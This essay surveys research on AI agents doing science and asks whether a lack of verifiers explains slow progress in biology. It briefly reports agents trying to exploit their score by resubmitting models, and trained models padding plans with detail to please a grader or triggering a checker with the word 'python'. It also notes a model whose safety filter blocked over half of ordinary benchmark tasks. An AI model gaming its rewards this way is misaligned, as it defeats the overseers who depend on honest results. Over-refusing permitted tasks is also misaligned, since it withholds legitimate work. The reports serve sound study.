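In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed in ways that could make a model unreliable. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude, and credits for other computing. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference. The two papers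 scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' initial ideas, but the agents rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not exist. Each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

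AI reviewers read the agents' drafts and served as a rough verifier. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never tried a fundamentally different approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had praised early drafts.

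This is a problem for the argument that verifiers help models at run time, because rejecting bad work helps only if the model can then produce something better. However, both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

The study was also limited to two questions, and its reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their judgement. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same faults appeared, although this agent found a more realistic dataset. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because of the company's restrictions on AI research.

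In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a score to improve. The agents worked on ten known faults in small open models, such as agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs or making unsupported claims. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the model to a separate program for testing.

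The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two shares. Closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 20%, but closing 50% of one and none of the other gives zero. A method therefore had to improve the model's score on every test to do well. A method was disqualified if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

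For each of the ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

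The agents succeeded even though they tried a narrow range of ideas. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. Agents that tried a wider range of ideas did not generally score higher, and giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not help either. These results are consistent with variety mattering less when ideas are easy to test.

A monitor found that agents tried to exploit the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope that random variation would improve its result. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Mistakes that nobody notices are a larger danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of AI safety research are hard to supervise, and that their results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that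 both people and agents miss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to such work.

The contrast between the two studies is good evidence that a clear score makes a model more productive, but the studies also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a new method every few hours or less, and they had to beat an untrained model on a set of tests. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce a paper worthy of a leading conference. An expert reviewer might also have rejected some of the successful training methods as too similar to earlier work.

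### What a verifier adds

In the successful cases, GPT-5 suggested new ingredients and Chen and colleagues' agents chose their own training methods, but people had already decided what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good result, and they accepted weak ones. A verifier can therefore make up for some of the judgement that the models lack.

This supports the run-time version for problems that people have already framed well. Existing models could probably do more in biology if more of its questions had tests like measuring a protein's glow. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that models already have the ideas needed for open-ended science and only need a way to sort them. Public speed records did not accelerate, and the glutamic acid project needed a variable that nobody had included.

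Training a model with a verifier is mostly untested, because researchers usually added the verifier to an already trained model. Smith and colleagues think their laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning, so training a model on this kind of experiment may be practical. Such a model might learn to design better recipes, but it is unclear whether it would also learn to recognise when a recipe is failing because the experiment leaves out an important variable.

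## Whether open-ended science can be given a verifier

A robot can measure how brightly a protein glows, but no instrument measures whether a new theory is worth years of work. Better laboratories could eventually supply a verifier for such judgements if the only obstacle is money. But if no verifier exists while an idea is still new, more spending won't give developers one to train models with.

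Dwarkesh Patel argued for something close to the second view in 2026, in an interview with the quantum computing pioneer Michael Nielsen on the Dwarkesh Podcast and then in an essay on the podcast's site. He says that experiments have often taken decades or centuries to favour the right theory, and have sometimes favoured the wrong one in the meantime. He is replying to people who expect AI to do as well in science as in programming because scientists can test theories much as programmers test code.

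### Three cases from the history of science

In 1543 Copernicus published a model in which the planets orbit the Sun. It predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, which astronomers had corrected for centuries. It wasn't simpler either. Ptolemy had let the planets move unevenly around the Earth. Copernicus rejected this on philosophical grounds, and to avoid it he had to add more epicycles, which are small circles that ride on larger ones.

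His model did explain naturally why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's later model, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, had the same two advantages. On Patel's account, a strict believer in testing could not have rejected Brahe's model until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured the slight shift in a star's position that the Earth's motion causes. Astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before then.

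The second case concerns two planets that strayed from the paths Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, turning 43 arcseconds more per century. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Nielsen argues that nobody could have known beforehand that an unseen planet would explain Uranus's orbit but that Mercury's would require a new theory.

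In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Most measurements came close, but chlorine's weight was 35.5. His followers blamed impurities, yet no chemical reaction removed them. They suggested that weights might come in halves, but a better measurement gave 35.46. Scientists took most of a century to discover isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight but behave alike in chemical reactions. Natural chlorine has roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, so its average weight is about (3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5.

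A reader commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a verifier trained on existing data "would have penalized the right answer". In 1543, a reward for fitting the data of the time would have favoured Ptolemy over Copernicus, even with a bonus for simplicity. In the nineteenth century, more precise measurement of chlorine's atomic weight would have lowered the reward for Prout's hypothesis. A model rewarded for predicting Neptune would have learned to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

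Patel concludes that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train models for big conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks a community of AI scientists would need members with different biases, and each member would have to keep working on an unpopular idea for decades in case it turned out to be right.

### How far the argument reaches

In these cases, checking a specific claim was often easy. Astronomers needed only a telescope to confirm that Neptune was there, but they had no way to check whether Newton's theory would keep leading them to unseen planets. So a prediction can have a verifier even when the research programme behind it has none.

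Much of the biology that people want from AI consists of specific claims. A trial, however slow, can show whether ripasudil preserves sight, whichever theory of retinal disease is eventually accepted. Patel makes a similar distinction between local problems, such as how a protein folds, and theories like general relativity. His argument therefore can't explain why models have found few new uses for old drugs, and neither can the claim that models can't invent concepts. His argument applies better to open-ended questions, such as why retinas degenerate.

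Human scientists had no verifier for new theories either. Physicists generally accepted Einstein's special relativity well before an experiment around 1940 showed that fast-moving particles called muons decay more slowly, as the theory predicts. They must have used other signs of a good theory. Nielsen suggests that one sign is explaining many things with a single set of ideas, as Newton's theory of gravity did for the planets, falling objects and the tides. A developer could try to reward this. Nielsen doubts that any fixed method would be enough, because scientists get stuck precisely where the methods that worked before stop working. That is a good reason to doubt that a fixed reward could train a model for every future breakthrough. But people learned to judge theories without such a reward, so its absence doesn't show that models can't.

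The three histories are also unusual. Nielsen says that nearly all apparent exceptions to an accepted theory turn out to have an ordinary explanation. In the 1990s, for example, the Pioneer spacecraft were slightly off their predicted positions, and some people wondered whether general relativity was wrong. The accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than the other. A reward that favoured accepted theories would therefore be right most of the time. A model trained on it could make many useful discoveries but would be unlikely to overturn a theory.

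A reward for a scientific idea can also use evidence that emerged after the idea was proposed. Developers have centuries of such evidence, and several research groups have tried to turn the record of past science into a substitute for a verifier.

### Grading research plans with rubrics

A supervisor can criticise a student's plan before anyone runs an experiment. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this idea to build a reward. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and a *rubric* from each. The rubric listed ten features that a good plan should have. One paper, for example, was about improving the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Its rubric required the proposed method to be fully automatic and to work out when to stop making changes.

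The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the model, which was also given the rubric, graded the plan item by item. It rejected an item if the relevant part of the plan was vague, wasteful, poorly justified or otherwise broke one of seven general guidelines. A plan that satisfied six of the ten items scored 0.6, and a plan longer than 750 words lost one point. The copy was no more capable than the original model, but it could still be a useful grader because checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing one.

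Experts in machine learning then compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The method also improved plans for medical research, as graded by other language models. Training on medical papers improved plans for machine learning by 15%, which suggests that many fields share some of what makes a plan good.

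Nobody carried out the plans. The experts also found that the trained model's plans had become more complicated, and they preferred those plans on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons. Because the rubrics came from finished papers, a plan could lose marks for differing from the researchers' approach, even if its own approach was better.

### How a model can please a judge without being right

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

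The same thing can happen with any imperfect judge. The judge's score is the plan's true quality plus an error, and training raises the total whether the increase comes from quality or error. Suppose one plan deserves 6 points and gets 6, while another deserves 5 but gets 2 extra for impressive detail. The judge scores the worse plan higher, 7 to 6, so the model learns to write more like it. Early in training, real improvements may be easy to find, and quality and score rise together. When they become harder to find, adding detail is an easier way to raise the score.

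A stronger grader revealed the problem in this case, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a grader. Goel and colleagues say human experts would then have to do the checking. Laboratory assays have systematic errors too, but their readings don't depend on how well a proposal is written.

Systems built to do research from beginning to end have rarely had a better check on their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, mostly for research on AI itself. Nine ran a closed loop in which results guided the next step. In seven of the nine, the only check was a mechanical re-run, and the developers of another claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed. The only system with an externally validated check was built before language-model agents existed. These counts are approximate because the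 people classifying the systems agreed less about autonomy than about simpler matters, such as which files the developers had released.

### Learning research taste from the record

*Research taste* is skill in judging which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before the results are known. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models this skill using citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. A model read the titles and abstracts of both papers and was rewarded for picking the more cited one. The best version picked correctly in about 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. It did equally well on papers published after those in its training data. Models trained only on computer science papers also improved at judging papers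 in mathematics and physics.

The researchers then used a smaller judge of this kind to train another model to propose ideas. This model wrote several follow-up ideas to a published paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time.

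The citation data accounted for only part of that gain, because the ideas still won 73% of the time when the researchers repeated the training with an ordinary model as the judge. No one has tested the ideas, and the training may partly have taught the model to write in a way that other language models rate highly.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of merit, since they depend on fashion and on the journal's prestige. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the journal's standing itself as the measure in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced each paper to a short pitch that gave its question and theory but not its methods or results, and trained models to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for management research, the only field in which they also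 tested people.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |

The best trained model had only 4 billion parameters, so judging pitches this way does not seem to need a very large model. Training directly on the right answers worked better than rewarding a model for reasoning its way to them, although such rewards have worked very well in mathematics.

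But the comparison with editors favours the models, which had been trained on thousands of pitches labelled under the same scheme as the test. The test was also small, with 120 pitches and about three expert ratings for each. A journal may also accept a paper because of striking results, which nobody could have known from the pitch. Gong and colleagues themselves treat a journal's tier as a stand-in for quality.

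A model trained on citations or journal tiers learns what a field has valued so far. That may be enough to sort ordinary research ideas, which are the great majority. It would help little in judging an idea like Prout's, which would have looked bad to most chemists for decades.

### Predicting experiments before anyone runs them

The outcome of an experiment is a more objective test, because someone has measured it. A developer could hide the results of finished experiments and reward a model for predicting them. A model that predicted well could then screen new ideas, as an accurate simulator of cells could. Existing models fall far short of this on two benchmarks.

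*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which of their answers were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was easy to predict. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments by relying on experts' most confident predictions, but not on models'.

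Training may remove this weakness. After training on a few thousand labelled examples in each field, Gong and colleagues' models were more confident when they were right. The models in *SciPredict*, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had no comparable training for the task and are no longer the strongest available.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer models, which could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. Each task asked them to rank a set of experiments by the measured result. In one task, for instance, the same chemical reaction ran with 13 different additives, and the model had to rank them by yield. Without ties, the score for a ranking of n experiments is

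1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual rank, and Σ means the sum over all the experiments. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. With four experiments, swapping the middle two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score, 0.478, though its safety filter blocked more than half of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 100 and averaged 0.431. In a typical run, a model ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers chose many of the tasks partly by how well Astra did on them in trial runs, so the scores may not be typical of laboratory work in general.

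Another 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, so the models could not have read the answers. Of the 13 combinations of model and settings, 12 still did better than chance, which shows some real ability to predict. But this ability varied greatly with what the laboratory had measured. The models ranked battery electrolytes almost perfectly by conductivity, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95, but scored only −0.55 to 0.07 when they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand.

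The models' rankings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and rewarding a model for agreeing with the others would reinforce the mistakes they share. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra typically took 4.8 times as long as at medium and scored no better. A model that gets 64% of pairs right could help a laboratory decide what to test first, but the laboratory would still need to run the tests.

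### Surrogates for an assay

A *surrogate* is a statistical model that estimates the result of an expensive test. Bayesian optimisation, which the laboratory in Japan used, relies on one. Yu and colleagues combined Bayesian optimisation with a language model that proposes the candidates. The surrogate predicts how well each candidate will do, with an estimate of the uncertainty, and a selection rule picks which ones to test.

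Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 0.70 for molecule A, give or take 0.05, and 0.60 for molecule B, give or take 0.30. A rule that adds the uncertainty to the prediction would give A 0.75 and B 0.90, so B would be tested. B might turn out much better than A, and testing it would improve the surrogate's later predictions more than testing A would.

In a task that required molecules with several good properties at once, this combination did more than 60% better than either a language model or Bayesian optimisation alone. In antibody design, its candidates had 18% lower binding energy, which means tighter binding, than those found by a language model alone.

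Real tests keep correcting the surrogate, which is an advantage over a judge trained once on old papers. If the search picks a candidate only because the surrogate overrates it, the next test will reveal the mistake. The risk is greatest for candidates unlike anything tested so far, where the surrogate's predictions are very unreliable, and many of the most original ideas are of this kind. Yu and colleagues also exclude research whose goal nobody can yet state. A surrogate can reduce the number of real tests a search needs, but it can't provide a verifier for a question that has no agreed test.

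### Whether skill carries over from mathematics and code

Biology would have less need for its own verifier if training on mathematics and code made models better at everything. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far such training carries over in a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers, and another on 5,000 conversation prompts, using a learned judge.

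| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics with a verifier | Trained on conversation with a learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's programming. It also improved the model's conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. More checkable problems did not seem to close that gap. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored only 30.3% in conversation.

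Conversation is a poor proxy for science. Another language model also judged the conversations, so the copy trained with a learned judge may partly have learned preferences that language models share. The science questions are more relevant, and training on mathematics did not improve performance on them. But there are only about 200 of these questions, so the difference between the two copies could be due to chance.

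Other results are mixed. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at coding, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. Training on code improved most other skills in a model already trained to follow instructions, but damaged most of them in a model without that training, partly because it began giving answers in the wrong format.

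The training version of the argument about verifiers depends on skills transferring poorly from fields where answers can be checked to fields where they can't. These experiments suggest that the skills transfer in part, but the models were small, and no experiment tested whether a model became better at choosing which experiment to run.

Judging what is worth studying may be a separate skill even within mathematics, since a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however dull the theorem. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) asked people and 12 language models to rate how interesting and difficult competition problems were. The models' average ratings of interest were fairly close to those of 63 people recruited online. But most models did not reproduce the range of opinions among those people, and the reasons they gave matched people's only weakly.

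The reasoning models also tended to rate harder problems as more interesting. The link between the two ratings was at least 0.9 for these models and averaged 0.47 for people, where 1 means that one rating fully predicts the other. Training on hard problems with checkable answers could have caused this, but the study did not test for a cause. It also used school-level competition problems, and models may choose differently among open research questions.

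The missing range of opinion is a problem for Patel's proposal, because a thousand copies of a model with a single standard for what is interesting would not sustain rival research programmes. Using different models might help. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the ratings of a few well-chosen models, the spread matched the human spread about as closely as two halves of the human group matched each other.

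## Tests that could separate the explanations

The public record of AI discoveries can't show why biology lags behind mathematics, because the possible causes nearly always occur together. Mathematics has proof checkers, well-known lists of open questions, plenty of worked examples and heavy spending by AI companies. Research into why retinas degenerate has much less of each. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could produce the gap.

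Adding more fields to the comparison helps only if some have one advantage without the others. Suppose five fields have both fixed questions and verifiers that are easy to run, and another five have neither. If the first five advance faster, either advantage could explain the whole difference. The effect of spending is even harder to isolate. Companies have reason to spend most where checking is easy, because training works well there, so comparing only fields with equal spending would hide the effect that verifiers have by attracting spending.

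A few cases do not fit the pattern. Public speed contests have fixed questions and results that are easy to check, yet AI has not clearly accelerated them. Open-ended research on AI needs no laboratory, yet experts rejected the papers that agents wrote. But these cases differ from mathematics and biology in other ways, so they do not isolate a single cause. METR adds that even a direct test of a model's ability to make discoveries is hard to interpret. The result depends on the choice of problems, whether the model has already seen the answers, how much computing it uses, and how people, software and the model divide the work. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to hold all of these constant while changing one suspected cause at a time.

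### A two-by-two comparison

The simplest such experiment keeps the model, subject and budget the same, and varies whether the model has a verifier and whether it is given a question. Without a verifier, the model never learns which of its candidates passed, although the researchers check them all at the end. When the model has to choose its own question, the researchers give it data, instruments and a broad subject, such as the ageing retina.

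Open questions are harder for everybody, so human scientists should work under the same four conditions. The table lists how well models should do compared with those scientists under each explanation.

| Explanation | Question given, with verifier | Question given, no verifier | Question open, with verifier | Question open, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology is behind but not stalled | About level | Behind, but closing with each new model | Behind, but closing | Furthest behind, but closing |
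| Verifiers are missing: run-time version | Level or ahead | Well behind | Level or ahead | Well behind |
| Verifiers are missing: training version | Behind until retrained | Behind until retrained | Behind until retrained | Behind until retrained |
| The models fall short | About level | Somewhat behind | Well behind | Well behind |
| Experiments, data and institutions set the pace | About level | About level | About level | About level |

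The last row is level throughout because models and scientists would wait for the same experiments and lack the same data. On this view, both would speed up only when laboratory work gets faster or the data improve.

The most informative result is how much more a verifier helps when people supply the question than when they leave it open. Suppose that it raises a model's success rate from 10% to 40% on supplied questions, but only from 5% to 8% on open ones. The difference between a 30-point gain and a 3-point gain would mean that a verifier is valuable mainly after somebody has framed the problem. The run-time version, taken alone, implies that the two gains would be about the same size.

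*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* tested the two conditions without a verifier, using simulated rooms where one law of physics is altered. The only instructions to the 12 models were to explore and report what they learned. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. In one room, a red ball that had stopped started moving again by itself. Astra postponed its planned collision test to investigate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

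When the researchers told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. The two percentages fit 7 and 12 successes in 42 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also introduced the task and the clue together, so their effects can't be separated. No people tried the rooms, and a language model judged the reports. Still, the rooms respond instantly and need no ethics approval, so laboratory delays can't explain why 11 models found nothing. A lack of turns doesn't explain Astra's results either, because with a limit of 500 turns instead of 100, it still stopped after about 40 and did no better.

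### A verifier at run time, then in training

The two versions of the verifier argument differ about when a verifier matters, so one test would add the verifier in two stages. The task could be one that robots already handle, such as improving the recipe for making a protein outside cells. One copy of a model would propose mixtures without seeing any results. A second would see the results as it worked. A third would also see them as it worked, but would first be trained on results from other proteins. Each copy would have the same number of mixtures tested.

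If the run-time version is right, the second copy will do far better than the first, and training will add little. If the training version is right, most of the gain will come with the third copy. If biology is merely behind, a newer model with no special training should soon match the third copy. Some tasks should also leave out an important ingredient, because critics of the models would expect training to help with ordinary recipes but not with noticing what is missing. A gain in any of these tasks would do little to refute Blekhman, whose argument is about the approvals and the testing in animals and patients that come after such an assay.

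In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both stages in AI research, where computers can do the experiments. Their system turns a model's written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. In the run-time stage, models wrote 50 or 80 ideas per round and used the scores to write more, partly by combining earlier successes. Within ten rounds, the best idea raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%. On a second task, the search cut a small language model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

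In the training stage, the scores served as rewards. The average idea improved, but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. This favours the run-time version, but Si and colleagues searched with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and trained a different model, the open Qwen3-30B. Rewarding every decent idea may also be a poor way to train for discovery, which needs one excellent idea. A proper test would use the same model throughout, but outsiders can't retrain the strongest models without help from the companies that own them.

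### Changing the price and errors of a check

In a simulated science, researchers can set how much of an agent's budget each check uses and how often the checker makes mistakes. *DiscoverPhysics* would suit this test because its simulator produces data on demand from a force law the designer chose. An agent could have a budget of 1,000 units and submit proposed laws to a checker that uses 1, 10 or 100 units each time. In other runs, the units used per check would stay the same and the checker would make more mistakes.

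If the main obstacle is a lack of verifiers, the number of correct laws should fall steeply as checks become more expensive. If the problem is the models' ideas, many worlds will stay unsolved even when checks are free, because the models never propose the right law. If biology is only behind mathematics, a newer model should do better at every price. The designer could also add a long wait before each experiment and limit the number of experiments, while keeping the price of a check fixed. If experiments and institutions set the pace, these changes should matter most.

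Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, separate false positives from false negatives, which are right answers that a checker rejects. When the mistakes are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (rate of false positives) − (rate of false negatives).

The hypothetical drug assay that passed 5% of useless drugs and missed 20% of working ones has J = 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75, so a model should learn from it at roughly three-quarters of the normal speed. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

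Random mistakes by a verifier often do little harm to training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, mostly in mathematics and code. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But tolerance varies, and another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

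Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random ones. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the word "python" could make the checker accept a wrong answer, and the share of right answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The laboratory equivalent might be a compound that glows on its own and so gives a misleading reading in an assay that measures brightness. The test should include checkers with systematic errors as well as random ones.

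A simulation could show how models respond to expensive or faulty checks, but biologists would still have to measure how expensive and faulty their own checks are.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can't find out whether a current model could have made a famous discovery, because the model has already read about it. They can avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before the discovery. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Demis Hassabis proposed giving an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

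The explanations differ about which later discoveries such a model should make. If models can only recombine ideas, it should find connections between known facts but no new concepts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 had to propose a physical possibility that classical theory did not contain. If data are the main limit, the model should make discoveries whose evidence existed by the cut-off date, including some that need a new concept, but miss those whose evidence came later. If the run-time version is right, the correct answer should appear among thousands of candidates, even if the model can't pick it out. If the training version is right, rewarding the model for correct answers to other problems from the period should help. If models are merely behind, larger ones with the same cut-off should make more discoveries.

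CRISPR would suit this test, because biologists knew of the repeats for about twenty years before they understood them. Researchers could train a model only on text written before some point in that period, give it the bacterial and viral DNA sequences known by then, and ask it what the repeats were for.

Current models are too weak for a failure to mean much. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, written before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. But when they gave their models example Python programs, the models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. A model at that level would almost certainly fail to find general relativity, even if a stronger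 language model could.

Old text is also scarce and messy. The similar model TypewriterLM learned from only 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but still far behind the frontier models of 2026.

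Later knowledge can also leak into a model's training. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had wrong dates or modern introductions. Current Claude models also helped train it to hold a conversation, and they may have passed on modern ideas. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks using 2,344 historical events. It measures how surprising each event is to a model and asks the model to recall it. If the model correctly recalls something that happened after its cut-off, it was probably trained on later text.

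The choice of evidence to show a model can also reveal the answer. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model first trained on text written before 1900, then trained with reinforcement learning to explain observations that contradict the physics in that text, such as the photoelectric effect. Someone who knew how physics turned out selected those observations, whereas Planck and Einstein had to work out for themselves which anomalies mattered.

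More recent cut-offs allow much stronger models. *InquiTree* (2026) compared agents on papers from before and after their models' training ended, and reports that they did worse on the later ones. But a model's stated cut-off is only approximate. *IdeaScientist* (2026) stops its agents from looking up papers published since January 2026, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models had never seen them. Training a new model for each year would be safer. *SciTBERT* (2026) does this for 2013 through 2025, but with small models trained to fill in missing words, not to write hypotheses.

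This test would also count a correct idea as a mistake if nobody had tried it, because it recognises only the discoveries that people went on to make. No amount of old text would fix this. Uzunoglu and colleagues had the same problem with new materials, because their models got credit only for naming the exact material in the database.

### Ranked candidates in one blinded assay

Robin ranked its drug candidates before anyone tested them. A reader of Blekhman's essay points out that Robin's developers judged this ranking by its consistency and its agreement with experts, which doesn't show whether the higher-ranked drugs worked more often. The reader suggests adding two or three low-ranked candidates to each round of testing and comparing their results with those of the higher-ranked candidates over many rounds.

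A fuller version would compare three groups of candidates: those a model ranked highest, those it ranked low, and those specialists chose without seeing the model's list. Technicians would test them all in the same assay without knowing which group each belonged to. Researchers would decide beforehand what counts as a hit and exclude drugs with published results in similar assays, since a model could rank those highly because the results were in its training data.

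If the run-time version is right, the model generates good candidates but can't tell which are best, so its high-ranked and low-ranked groups should do about equally well, and not much worse than the specialists' group. The training version and the view that models fall short both predict that the specialists' group will do clearly better. Training the model on earlier assay results should then close most of the gap if the training version is right, but little of it if models fall short. If biology is only behind, the high-ranked group's lead over the low-ranked group should grow with each new model. If experiments are the bottleneck, the model's best candidates should already do as well as the specialists', and the limit is how many candidates a laboratory can test.

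The test needs more candidates than one might expect. Suppose that 20% of the high-ranked candidates are hits and 5% of the low-ranked ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. The number of candidates in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

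where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.0475) / 0.0225 ≈ 72.3,

or 73 candidates in each group and 219 in all three. This formula, the unpooled normal approximation, is a little optimistic when hits are few, and more exact methods ask for nearly 90 per group. If the low-ranked group's hit rate were 10% instead of 5%, each group would need nearly 200.

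Published studies of AI-proposed drugs often test only a handful. With ten candidates in each group, if one group had no hits, the other would need at least five for the difference to be convincing. If the true hit rates were 20% and 5%, a test of this size would give a convincing result only about one time in 50. Robin's two hits among several candidates are therefore almost no evidence about the quality of its ranking. If each round added two or three low-ranked drugs, as the reader suggests, it would take 25 to 37 rounds to test 73 of them.

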